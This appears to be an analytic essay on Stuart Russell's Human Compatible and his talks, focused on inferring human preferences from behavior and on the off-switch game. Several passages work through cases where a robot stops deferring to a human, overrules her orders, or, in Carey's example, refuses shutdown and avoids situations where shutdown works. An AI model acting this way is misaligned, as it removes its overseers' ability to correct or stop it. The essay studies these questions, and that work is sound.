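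On the same page, a robot called Robbie tries to work out whether a woman called Harriet prefers aisle seats. She has accepted a window seat without checking the seat map. Robbie reasons that she probably noticed which seat it was and probably wasn't in a hurry, so she is likely to be indifferent or to prefer the window. The inference depends on an assumption about her planner, namely what she would have done if she had cared. If she never gets around to checking anything, accepting the seat is very weak evidence of her tastes.

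### Tastes or mistakes

In the chapter on human complications, Russell repeatedly describes behavior that fits two different accounts. In one example, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, volunteers held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for 60 seconds at 14 °C followed by 30 seconds at 15 °C. Most of them would rather repeat the longer version, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments of an experience and mostly neglect how long it lasted.

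Kahneman calls the choice a mistake, though Russell finds him ambivalent about it. Russell replies, on pages 239 and 240, that no law requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Someone might prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments worth 10 each, even though the total is lower. Because the same data can be interpreted as showing either an error or a possible preference, repeating the cold-water experiment with more people would not settle the question.

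In an example on page 243, Harriet says that she wants her preferences to change so that she doesn't want cake as much. Russell answers that she already prefers a future with less cake, and that she really wants to change her "cognitive architecture" so that she acts on this preference. He sees her as a weak-willed dieter, and most people would agree with him.

On the next page Russell asks what has changed when a nudge, such as an employer's redesigned choice of pension plans, permanently alters what someone does. It could be her underlying preferences or her cognitive architecture, which he describes as what turns preferences into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call the same thing the planner. Russell guesses that the change is usually a bit of both, but he doesn't say how to find the proportions.

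The sharpest example is partly in the notes. On page 231 Russell considers having machines give little or no weight to envy when they help people. One difficulty, he says, is that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but also envies him is hard to distinguish from an Alice who cares a little and feels no envy. In a note on page 319 he gives a formula for Alice's utility, the total value of an outcome to her. Without its terms for pride, it reads

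U = (1 + E) × a + (C − E) × b,

where a and b are Alice's and Bob's well-being, C is how much she cares about his, and E is how much she envies him. If C is 0.8 and E is 0.2, she weighs her own well-being at 1.2 and Bob's at 0.6. If C is 0.5 and E is zero, the weights are 1 and 0.5. Either way she counts Bob half as much as herself, so the two Alices make the same choices in every situation the formula covers.

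Under this formula, it is impossible to tell the two Alices apart from their behavior, so "hard" is an understatement. The difference would matter to a machine that ignored envy, because it should give Bob a weight of 0.8 on behalf of one Alice and 0.5 on behalf of the other. Russell calls the formula oversimplified and notes that real envy usually attaches to visible things such as status and possessions, which might help identify the envious Alice. Both Alices are also perfectly rational, so this is not the 2018 result. But it shows how easily a writer can call a question merely difficult when the available behavior cannot settle it.

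### Learning the way children do

After discussing Lee Sedol, Russell describes working back from behavior to preferences as "a very serious research problem" for AI, cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience. It seems possible to him because people manage to do some of it. They learn their values from others, with a little guidance from biology. On page 241 he adds that children are quite possibly running some form of inverse reinforcement learning all the time to explain what their parents and friends do.

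Armstrong and Mindermann attribute people's ability to infer each other's preferences to shared assumptions that nobody learns from observation. Russell's explanation is surprisingly close to theirs. He says people have an advantage because they can use their own minds to simulate someone else's. A child can reason that if she wanted something, she would do just what her mother is doing, so her mother must want that thing. The child is assuming that her mother's planner resembles her own, and she doesn't have to infer this from her mother's behavior because she has a similar mind. Russell then says that machines do not have this advantage.

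So the argument from human ability shows only that an observer who starts with suitable assumptions can often tell what people want. An observer without those assumptions might not be able to learn them by watching, and a machine lacks them until somebody supplies them.

It is also unclear how good people are at inferring preferences from behavior. A child who watches her mother feed coins into a slot machine may conclude that her mother wants to play, when her mother wants to stop. Asking the mother would help in practice, but it would not provide an independent check. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig as evidence that even the order of questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

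Russell proposes studying the main ways in which people depart from rationality, so that machines can learn preferences from behavior that shows those departures. People act within routines, for instance. While Russell is typing a sentence, it does not occur to him to burn down his house for the insurance money, so his continuing to type is no evidence that he has considered the alternatives and rejected them. People also act on emotion. If Harriet slaps her ten-year-old in a moment of anger, Robbie should normally put it down to frustration and poor self-control, not sadism.

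These proposals are sensible, and each includes a judgment about what counts as a lapse. Russell expects the details to come from research on human cognition. Such research could help, because the 2018 theorem covers only people's behavior, not what happens in their brains. But inferring preferences from brain activity takes further assumptions, as in the example of Alice's poker hand.

### The missing citation

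The natural place for Russell to cite the 2018 paper is note 35 to chapter 9, which belongs to the passage on understanding human cognition. He explains there that we need a software-level model of how preferences generate behavior, not detailed knowledge of neurons. This describes a planner well, but he cites nobody for it. The notes to the four chapters that set out his approach do not mention the paper. The index has no entry for Mindermann and lists Armstrong only for page 221, in connection with his example of machines that would keep people in coffins on heroin drips.

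In the notes to the same chapter, Russell cites a paper of his own from the 2018 volume of the same conference and another paper from 2019, so timing does not explain the omission.

Russell had also been in contact with the work, since Armstrong and Mindermann thank him in their acknowledgments, along with Hadfield-Menell and another researcher, Rohin Shah. On page 297, Russell names Hadfield-Menell and Shah among the people with whom he developed the book's main technical ideas. But authors thank people for anything from detailed comments on a draft to a single conversation. The acknowledgment does not show that Russell read the final version or agreed with it, let alone that he decided to keep it from his readers. He may have felt that his pages on Lee Sedol covered the point, or thought the theorem too trivial to mention or the conjecture too uncertain.

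Penguin reissued the book in 2023 with an afterword of about 25 pages on developments since 2019. Russell left the passage about rationality on page 26 unchanged.

### Level 3, and whether it is enough

*Human Compatible* (2019) reaches level 3 on the scale of disclosure. Russell tells readers that a machine needs an account of the thinking that produces people's mistakes, but he does not tell them that watching people can never supply that account. Readers who combine the third principle with the research program on page 233 will probably expect scientists to discover the account the way they discover other facts about people.

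There is a good case for stopping at that point in a book for general readers. The practical lesson is the same at levels 3 and 4, since either way somebody has to build a model of human error. The theorem concerns an observer with no idea how people think, and nobody proposes to build a machine like that. The 2018 result is surprising because Occam's razor fails, but explaining that failure would mean discussing the lengths of computer programs and would end in an unproved conjecture. Russell's main aim is to persuade people that machines should not pursue fixed objectives, and his argument for that does not depend on whether the missing model is discovered or assumed.

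However, level 4 bears on a question that general readers do ask. Russell says on page 177 that the most common misunderstanding of his proposal is that he wants to install his own value system in machines, and he quotes the usual question, "Whose values are you going to put in?" He answers that nobody should put in any. Machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, with billions of separate models if necessary. But a machine can predict everything the cake eater does and still be unable to tell which of the four accounts of what he wants is right. Choosing among them requires deciding what counts as a mistake on his part, which is partly a decision about values.

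It is much less to put in than a complete morality. Hardly anyone would dispute it in the case of Lee Sedol or a helicopter pilot, but people do dispute it when the behavior is heavy drinking, religious fasting or staying in a miserable job. A reader at level 3 could reasonably think such cases can be left to psychologists. One more sentence on page 233 would have corrected that impression without weakening Russell's case against fixed objectives.

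## The claim that a machine will learn preferences exactly in the long run

On page 200 of *Human Compatible*, Russell considers whether Robbie, the robot in the off-switch game, will eventually stop deferring to Harriet, a question he expects readers to have. Robbie lets Harriet switch him off because he is unsure what she wants, and he becomes less unsure the longer he watches her.

Russell answers "yes and yes." The first yes is benign because, as long as Robbie's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences, he will become increasingly certain and increasingly accurate. If she values paperclips at 12¢ and staples at 88¢, he will eventually learn that. From then on he does exactly what she would have done in his place, so she never wants to switch him off. The second yes is less benign because, if Robbie rules out her true preferences at the start,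 he can become certain of false ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result matters more here than anywhere else in the book. Russell is describing what a machine would learn from unlimited observation, and they proved that even complete knowledge of someone's behavior cannot rule out any reward function. The two claims are compatible only because Russell's depends on conditions he does not state in the passage.

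### What the claim requires

Bayesian learning works by multiplication. Each time Harriet makes a choice, Robbie updates the odds between two theories of what she wants:

new odds = old odds × P(choice | first theory) / P(choice | second theory).

The odds will settle on Harriet's true preferences only if Robbie's model of how she chooses is right and different preferences predict different choices in the situations he observes. If both hold, the evidence favors her true preferences on average, and the odds in their favor grow exponentially.

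Suppose Harriet never makes mistakes and Robbie knows it. He offers her seven paperclips for a staple. The paperclips are worth 84¢ to her and the staple is worth 88¢, so she refuses. She accepts eight, which are worth 96¢. If the values of one paperclip and one staple always add up to a dollar, as they do in the book, Robbie can infer from her refusal that a paperclip is worth less than 12.5¢ to her, and from her acceptance that it is worth more than 11.1¢. He can narrow the range further with finer offers.

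Even if Harriet is perfectly rational, the choices she faces may not reveal her exact preferences. In the book's paperclip game, she makes two staples whenever she values a paperclip at less than 44.6¢, so Robbie cannot distinguish a value of 12¢ from one of 30¢, however often she plays. Russell notes on page 196 that in this game Robbie "never learns Harriet's preferences exactly," but learns enough to act optimally for her. Offers of the kind just described would remove this ambiguity.

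The condition about how Harriet chooses is harder to meet. Russell says on page 193 that in this first version of the theory she acts according to her preferences. But just before the passage on long-run learning, he drops that assumption and considers a Harriet who sometimes acts against her own interests. He then makes his claim "as a general matter," and readers will naturally take it to cover this Harriet too.

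The research behind the claim was more specific. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, uses the same condition, that the robot's prior gives some probability to the truth, but it also assumes that the person is noisily rational and that the robot knows this.

### A million cups of coffee

Suppose Harriet picks coffee over tea nine times in ten. Robbie considers two explanations. In one, she prefers coffee and chooses what she prefers 90 percent of the time. In the other, she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers only 10 percent of the time. He starts out thinking the first explanation is 95 percent likely. After a million choices, 900,000 of them coffee, the odds are

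(95 / 5) × (0.9 / 0.9)^900,000 × (0.1 / 0.1)^100,000 = 95 / 5.

If Harriet prefers tea, Robbie met Russell's condition by initially giving the truth a 5 percent chance, but after a million cups he still gives it a 5 percent chance.

The tea explanation is a case of the reversed pair, but it is plausible. Harriet may prefer tea because coffee keeps her awake at night, yet drink coffee out of habit because the machine is next to her desk.

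Robbie would learn quickly if he assumed that she chooses well nine times in ten. Each coffee would then multiply the odds in favor of coffee by nine, and each tea would divide them by nine. Starting from even odds, nine coffees and one tea would bring the odds to 9⁸ to one, or about 43 million to one. If he assumed that she chooses badly nine times in ten, the same ten choices would make him equally sure that she prefers tea.

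Robbie can use experiments to rule out particular combinations of tastes and habits, but not to learn Harriet's preferences exactly. He could move the coffee machine down the hall and put a kettle on her desk. If she switches to tea, he can discard the theory that she has a strong taste for coffee and usually acts on it. But he still can't tell whether she has always preferred tea and was too lazy to get it, or likes both and prefers whichever saves her a walk. By Theorem 1, every reward function has at least one planner that fits all the results.

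If a designer lets Robbie consider every possible way Harriet might choose, her real way is sure to be included. But different preferences then no longer predict different behavior, so he stops learning what she wants. If the designer instead gives him a single model of how she chooses, he can learn her preferences, but what he learns is only as accurate as the model.

### How Robbie becomes certain of something false

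In Russell's example of the less benign case, Robbie is sure from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to Harriet, when it is really worth 12¢. He will end up certain that it is worth 25¢. Russell explains why in note 16, assuming that Harriet's errors become exponentially rarer as they cost her more. Robbie offers her four paperclips for a staple, and she refuses. If paperclips were worth 25¢ and staples 75¢, she would have turned down a dollar's worth of paperclips to keep a 75¢ staple, a mistake of 25¢. If paperclips were worth 30¢ and staples 70¢, the mistake would be 50¢. Smaller mistakes are more likely, so her refusal is evidence for 25¢ over 30¢.

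The effect builds up fast. In a standard version of the noisily rational model, at one level of noise, people make a 25¢ mistake 27 percent of the time and a 50¢ mistake 12 percent of the time. Ten refusals then favor 25¢ over 30¢ by more than 3,000 to one.

Anyone who compares Robbie's predictions with Harriet's behavior can at least see that something is wrong. Once he has settled on 25¢, he predicts that she will accept the offer about three times in four, but she usually refuses.

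Even if Robbie starts by ruling out no preferences, he can also go wrong if his model of how Harriet chooses is mistaken. Suppose a paperclip is worth 30¢ to her and a staple 70¢, but she is reluctant to swap and trades only when she gains at least 50¢. She refuses to give up a staple for three paperclips, which would gain her 20¢, but accepts four, which gains her 50¢. If Robbie assumes that she takes every trade that benefits her, he concludes from the refusal that a paperclip is worth less than 25¢ to her and from the acceptance that it is worth more than 20¢. He has then ruled out the true value of 30¢, which he initially considered possible.

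Robbie could discover the problem by offering trades in the other direction. Harriet won't give up one paperclip for a staple, although she would gain 40¢, so he would infer that a paperclip is worth more than 50¢ to her. No single value fits all her choices, but he can't tell from them how to repair the model. Her reluctance might be a bias that a helpful machine should work around, or she might really care about keeping what she has.

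To avoid false certainty, Russell proposes on pages 201 and 202 that a machine never rule out any logically possible preference. Harriet might pay to get rid of staples because she once stapled her finger to a table. She might care about the color of the sky, which does not appear on typical lists of climate concerns. Working from such a list, Robbie would turn the sky orange if that slightly improved the rainfall. Russell therefore wants Robbie to allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes, and to infer that one is affecting Harriet's decisions when he can't otherwise explain them. Russell knows of no working example, though he thinks the general idea fits within current machine learning.

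The remedy lets Robbie consider more things that Harriet might care about, but not more ways that she might choose. When Robbie can't explain one of Harriet's decisions, she may care about something that is not on his list, or she may have made a mistake. The host of AXRP asked Hadfield-Menell whether a machine could tell these two cases apart, and he answered that in at least some cases it could not. He imagined a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next. The pattern might be the anticipation of ice cream, and so represent a goal, or it might trigger a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. He said that it is impossible to tell which from observation without normative assumptions. So at least one researcher close to the book understood this limit.

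### Letting Harriet explain

So far Robbie has only watched, but Harriet could tell him that she prefers tea. Her statement is also behavior, so he can learn from it only if he assumes something about how her statements relate to her preferences. Suppose he assumes that what she says about drinks is true nine times in ten, and treats her statements as independent. His 95 percent confidence that she prefers coffee, which watching her choose a million cups could not lower, then falls to 68 percent the first time she says she prefers tea and to 19 percent the second time. But if he thinks she may reliably say the opposite of what she wants, her words can leave him as uncertain as her choices did.

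This is still progress, because most people would rather trust what Harriet says about tea than a theory of her coffee habit. The assumption is easier to defend, and she can explain things her choices would never show. It is weaker when people deceive themselves or say what others want to hear.

Teaching through actions has the same strengths and weaknesses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one step, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows one at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were working alone expects this move with certainty if she wants the first shape and with 50 percent probability if she wants the second, so it doubles its odds in favor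 of the first. If it initially gave the first shape a 20 percent probability, it now gives it 33 percent and builds the wrong shape, and assuming that she is even more rational doesn't help.

A robot can do better if it expects her to choose moves that show what she wants. If she wanted the second shape, she would have put the block on top to make that clear. She put it at the side, so the robot can infer after one move that she wants the first shape. This inference is sound if she does choose her moves this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether such robots rely too heavily on this assumption. They reply that these robots are more responsive to what the person does, even when the model is inaccurate.

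Hadfield-Menell described the extreme case on AXRP. If a person can type, one solution to an assistance game is for her to write down her whole reward function and let the robot do the rest. This conveys an enormous amount of information, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes it differently from how she encoded it. With many codes, a small mismatch could lead the robot to minimize what she values. The robot learns less from someone who is simply trying to do what she wants, but this relies on the milder assumption that people can more or less do what they want.

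### How many mistakes the off switch can survive

The safety argument in *Human Compatible* depends on the robot Robbie being willing to let Harriet switch him off. In the book's example, he can book her an expensive hotel whose value to her, after the price, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If he proposes the plan and lets her decide, there is a 60 percent chance that she likes the hotel, which is then worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she stops him, which is worth 0. Robbie therefore asks, because asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than either alternative.

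*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that if the person is rational, asking her is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

Now suppose that Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the hotel is like. She approves a good hotel with probability 1 − e, which contributes 18(1 − e). She also lets a bad one through with probability e. Bad hotels come up 40 percent of the time and are worth −20 on average, so they contribute −8e. Asking her is then worth

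18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

| Harriet's error rate | Value of asking | Value of booking without asking | Robbie's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.3 | 10.2 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 10 | Book |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Book |

The two options are equal when e is 8/26, or about 0.31. Above that, Robbie does better by going ahead without her.

Russell says that human error has this effect but does not work out the figures. On page 200, he says that the more randomly Harriet behaves, the more uncertain Robbie must be before deferring to her. He thinks this is right, since a self-driving car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway.

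Assuming a fixed error rate is pessimistic in one way, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose Harriet always gives the wrong answer when the hotel's value is within 10 of zero, and never otherwise. She is still wrong 20 percent of the time, but asking her is worth 17, compared with 12.8 if her mistakes were spread evenly.

To use any of this, Robbie needs to know how often she is wrong, and he can't find out by counting her vetoes. Suppose she vetoes 46 percent of hotels. She might like 60 percent of them and misjudge 30 percent, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. Or she might like 54 percent and never make a mistake. Robbie can work out either her error rate or the share of hotels she would like if he already knows the other. Recording which hotels she vetoes doesn't solve the problem, because if she turns down every hotel near the station, he still has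 to decide whether she dislikes noise or is wrong about how noisy they are.

Learning more about her preferences also makes Robbie less tolerant of her mistakes. Suppose he becomes confident that a hotel is worth between −10 and +60 to her. Booking it is now worth 25 on average, and he stops asking if he thinks she is wrong more than about 3 percent of the time. If he is certain of her preferences, any chance that she is wrong is enough to make him stop asking. This is harmless if his beliefs are correct, but if he has settled on the wrong value, he will treat her objections as mistakes when she most needs him to listen.

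### Robots with the wrong model

Milli and colleagues studied a robot that repeatedly receives orders from a person and decides whether to follow them. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what she wants than by always obeying. It learns more slowly from a more erratic person, but eventually gains more by overruling her. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for her.

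They then gave the robot a faulty model. If the robot misjudged how error-prone the person's orders were, this made no difference when it acted on whichever preferences best explained those orders, but it could mislead a robot that weighed all possible preferences by their probability. Leaving out a feature she cared about was much worse. If three options score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows about, no weighting of those features makes the middle option the single best choice, so the robot won't follow an order to choose it. She may have ordered it because of a third feature that the robot's designers forgot. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well.

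Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and tests whether its model can explain each one. If too many seem inexplicable, it keeps obeying. This helped in the simulations, and they advise designers to err on the side of obedience until models improve. The check can detect missing features because they lead to bad predictions, but a robot that has coffee and tea the wrong way round would pass because its predictions are perfect.

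*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a different robot that passes the check. This robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial period the person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions all appear correct. Afterwards the robot always performs the bad one, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

In Carey's main example, a robot can choose a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programming error gives a term the wrong sign and turns the −50 into 54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, and if she orders it to shut down, it calculates that continuing is worth more. She loses 50 in one case in twenty, an average loss of 2.5, while the most she can ever gain is 2. If programmers force the robot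 to obey the shutdown order, she can get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which that order works, the expected loss returns.

The theorems about deference do not cover this robot, because they assume its beliefs are the right ones given the evidence. Carey argued that an off switch is meant for cases in which the rest of the design has failed, so it should still work if the designers have made serious errors. Carey proposed instead a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately.

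### Whether the core idea survives

Russell expected others to complicate the model. He writes on page 200 that he is confident the core idea, the connection between deferential behavior and uncertainty about human preferences, "will survive these elaborations and complications."

One complication, which Russell later studied, is that people and machines have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant can tell which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about new-style code and runs old-style code without asking, because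 a mismatch there does little harm, the average is 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though she is perfectly rational and she and the assistant share the same goal. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information made the machine defer less.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds to this game by specifying a small set of utilities that guarantee, in a one-step version of it, that the machine accepts correction and shutdown. Designers have to choose these utilities in advance, which Russell hoped uncertainty would make unnecessary.

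Other work supports a weaker form of his claim. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But the hotel example shows that uncertainty isn't enough. Robbie is very uncertain about the hotel and still stops asking once he thinks Harriet is wrong more than 31 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted in 2016 that the machine must also assume that the person is effective at acting on her preferences.

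The ambiguity that prevents Robbie from learning Harriet's preferences exactly can even help keep him deferential. Suppose he thinks there is a 95 percent chance that Harriet always judges hotels correctly and a 5 percent chance that she always gets them wrong, and her behavior fits both. Asking her is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7, well above the 10 he would get by acting alone. He would stop asking only if he thought there was more than a 31 percent chance that she always gets them wrong. The off-switch argument can therefore work without the long-run learning Russell describes, provided the designers build in enough trust in human judgment at the start. They can't determine from Robbie's observations of Harriet how much trust she deserves.

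## Russell's talks, broadcasts and interviews

Russell was already making a version of the long-run claim in April 2017, in his TED conference talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes and then took two questions from the host, Chris Anderson. An undated copy of the talk's page lists 1,465,832 views, so the total is at least that high.

### Fifteen minutes at TED

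Russell told the audience that robots would learn what people want mainly by observing their choices, and guessed that this was the principle they found puzzling. He expected them to object on moral grounds that someone who sneaks downstairs at night to take food from the fridge doesn't want a robot that behaves the same way. He answered that the robot would understand the person's motivations without copying the behavior, and "maybe help you resist them, if appropriate."

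A robot that locks the fridge helps a weak-willed dieter but annoys someone who is just hungry, and Russell did not say how the robot would tell them apart.

Russell came closest to the problem in about half a minute on Lee Sedol, who made a losing move without wanting to lose. He said an observer has to work backwards through a model of human thinking and its limits to understand such a move. He called this "a very complicated model" but said that researchers can still work on understanding it. This is level 3, the same as the book, and about as much as anyone could have said eight months before the first preprint. His listeners probably thought of the model as a large, unfinished scientific project.

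A critic can fairly fault the talk for leaving out the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in 2000. Russell mentioned a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. He said the robot can understand this and will help with the school fees instead of stealing. He spoke as if the robot would simply know the official's motive, but a merely greedy official would take the same bribes. An observer could learn more by waiting to see whether the official stops once his youngest child has graduated.

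Russell also left the conditions on the mathematics out of the talk. He had the robot reason that a person will switch it off only if it is doing something wrong. This relies on the assumption of a rational human, which he compares in the book to an engineer's rigid beam, but on stage he did not say that he was assuming it. He went straight to a theorem that such a robot is "provably beneficial to the human." He considered people who might wrongly switch a robot off only in his reply to Anderson's second question, where he used an early version of the book's example of a small child in a self-driving car.

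Anderson first asked whether a robot might decide that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewrite its own goals. Russell answered that the robot will "only become more certain as it becomes more correct," because its designers will build it to interpret the evidence correctly. In the book, this claim depends on the robot's initial beliefs, a condition he did not mention here. The only difficulty he raised was that books are biased, since they mostly describe princes and other elite men. A fairer sample of human lives would correct that bias, but the robot would still need to know which human actions are mistakes.

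One of Russell's two reasons for optimism was the enormous amount of data, since most writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. Such data will help a machine that already knows how complaints relate to what people want, but the 2018 result implies that a machine can't learn that relationship from the complaints themselves, however many it has.

The other reason was money. Russell said that if a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner because it didn't understand the cat's sentimental value, the headlines would end the whole industry. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to avoid mistakes that their customers notice, but much less reason to worry about a robot that brings a dieter cake every evening, because it might sell very well.

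### Russell's reply to the 2018 result

Russell discussed the result directly in October 2019, the month his book came out. Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute's podcast, had recently interviewed Armstrong, and he asked Russell about the claim that nobody can infer preferences from behavior without assumptions about rationality. Russell agreed that people are not perfectly rational but denied that it is "fundamentally impossible to recover information about preferences from human behavior."

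Russell then explained the difficulty himself, using the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Everyone assumes that Kasparov wanted to win, because he played strong moves, celebrated his victories and was angry with himself when he lost. But it is logically possible that he wanted to lose every game and his decision-making was exactly backwards. He would then play the best moves by mistake, and his attempts to look unhappy about winning would come out as joy. Russell connected this to what the philosopher Donald Davidson called radical interpretation. The Kasparov example also corresponds to the reversed pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8.

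Russell objected that the idea of a backwards Kasparov deprives the word "preference" of its meaning. If a player resigns every time he could checkmate his opponent in one move, it makes no sense to say that he really wants to win. An observer should therefore start with choices that take almost no calculation. If someone picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be "daft" to say that they prefer the coal and are too stupid to take it. Russell called the underlying assumption "minimal rationality," meaning that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one.

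In chess, this assumption lets an observer infer whether a player wants to win. Suppose the observer assumes that players who want to win take an obvious checkmate 95 percent of the time, and that players who want to lose do so 5 percent of the time. Each checkmate taken multiplies the odds that the player wants to win by 19, so two multiply the odds by 361. If the same player then loses from a difficult position, the observer can attribute the loss to the difficulty.

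Russell told Perry that he knew the paper. He thought that he and Armstrong did not "radically disagree" and that the difference might be one of emphasis. He said the possibility of reversed explanations "doesn't worry me" because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time by assuming a minimum of rationality. By the time *Human Compatible* was published, Russell knew about the result and considered it harmless. That may be why he left it out of the book, though he did not say so.

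Russell's reply is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They hoped a few minimal assumptions would be enough to infer preferences, and Russell offered one. He would say the assumption is part of what "preference" means, so nobody has to add it. Even then, the machine does not learn the assumption by watching people, and someone has to build it in.

It is less clear that minimal rationality is enough. Assuming it rules out one explanation of the man who eats cake every evening, that he hates cake and gets an easy choice wrong every time. It doesn't rule out that he has no preferences, because if nothing matters to him, no choice is obvious. It also gives the wrong answer about the weak-willed dieter. Deciding whether to eat a slice of cake takes no more calculation than choosing between coal and money, so an observer who assumes minimal rationality will conclude that the dieter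 wants the cake.

Russell had listed weakness of will a few minutes earlier, along with short-sightedness and losing one's temper. People often fail in these ways when the choice is easy. The observer could look at the dieter's other easy choices, such as paying to join a slimming club. But then his easy choices conflict, and the observer has to decide which of them express what he wants. Russell said "generally", which allows for exceptions, but he didn't specify them. He acknowledged that in some real cases, what is driving a person's behavior may be ambiguous.

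The podcast reaches level 4. Listeners learned that an observer has to assume something about rationality, and the Kasparov example shows why more observation would not remove that need, since even Kasparov's delight at winning fits the reversed account. Russell also told listeners not to worry about it, but this does not lower the podcast's level, which depends on what it discloses.

### Two interviews in 2020

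*Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* is an interview that Carroll, a physicist, conducted early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Carroll asked whether such machines would become less uncertain over time. Russell said that a machine becomes certain only when it is correct, provided its initial beliefs cover every possible structure of human preferences. He had left out this condition at TED, and here he called it "a tall order." Once correct and certain, the machine would resemble Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what his employer wants better than the employer does.

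Russell thought it very unlikely that a machine would get anywhere near certainty about human preferences in a finite time, mainly because people don't know their own preferences about things they haven't experienced, rather than because they act irrationally. Nobody has ever changed the color of the sky, so nobody knows how people would feel about it. Russell had never smelled a durian, a fruit that some people adore and others can't bear, so he didn't know whether he would like it. A sixteen-year-old can't tell whether coal mining or library work would suit her better. New experience could settle all of these questions, whereas a dieter who eats cake already knows what it is like.

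Carroll also asked what happens if people's preferences change or contradict one another. Russell replied that the hardest part of his research program conceptually was probably the gap between actual humans and an idealized human with stable, consistent preferences. This was a change of emphasis from his TED talk, where he had said the hardest part was probably that there are so many people to serve. He had also told Perry that the case of one person and one machine was "relatively straightforward to solve."

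The stability of preferences troubled Russell most in his interview with Carroll. He asked which self a machine should serve if someone wants one thing for tomorrow but something else when tomorrow comes, and what would stop the machine from changing her preferences to make them easier to satisfy. More data about her would not answer the first question, so Russell was close to the idea of a normative assumption. But he did not tell Carroll's listeners that a machine needs an account of how people go wrong, so the interview is at level 2.

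In June 2020 Russell spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin began by summarizing the book, drawing largely on a summary by the researcher Rohin Shah. Wiblin said that connecting behavior with preferences is trivial for people but has so far been "incredibly hard" for machine-learning systems, and that solving the problem will take help from psychology and neuroscience.

Russell made inferring human preferences sound easier. He said that people interpret one another's purposes so naturally that they often don't notice doing it. In his account, a machine could form a general picture of human preferences from books, including novels, and then refine it for each individual. It might learn that someone is a vegan and voted for Donald Trump, and try to reconcile the two.

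Later, when Wiblin raised the treatment of animals, Russell said that it is important to distinguish what people do from what they prefer. People are making the earth uninhabitable by burning fossil fuels, but in his view they don't prefer that outcome, and machines could help them notice the discrepancy. Most people would probably agree with him, but the same behavior also fits people who care very little about the next few centuries. Russell ruled that out by judging the behavior to be short-sighted, and a machine would need some basis for the same judgment.

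Russell stressed that his three principles are not enough to guarantee safety, and that theorems hold for abstract models that do not match the world exactly. His example was a machine that gets around its design by persuading a person to rewire it. In discussing the remaining research with Wiblin, he said that a theorem about people and machines has to specify what the person is expected to do. That is an assumption about the planner, but he presented it as the usual narrowing of a research problem. The interview is at level 2, mainly because of Wiblin's introduction.

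### The Reith Lectures

In 2021, Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), he would argue that the current approach to AI is wrong and suggest a new model. The fourth lecture, the most relevant here, dealt with human control over increasingly capable systems, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). Russell recorded it at Britain's National Innovation Centre for Data, and the BBC scheduled it for 22 December.

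The lectures aired on Radio 4 and the World Service, where an interviewer for the World Economic Forum heard them. By then the 2018 result had been public for four years, so Russell could have included it. The lectures' level depends on what he said about irrational behavior, and the announcements and summaries don't give enough detail to determine that.

### Which caveats went first

At TED, Russell told the audience that a machine needs a complicated model of human thinking. He did not mention that his theorem assumes a sensible human, or that certainty is safe only if the machine starts with suitable beliefs. When he spoke with Carroll, he included the condition on the machine's beliefs but left out the model of human error.

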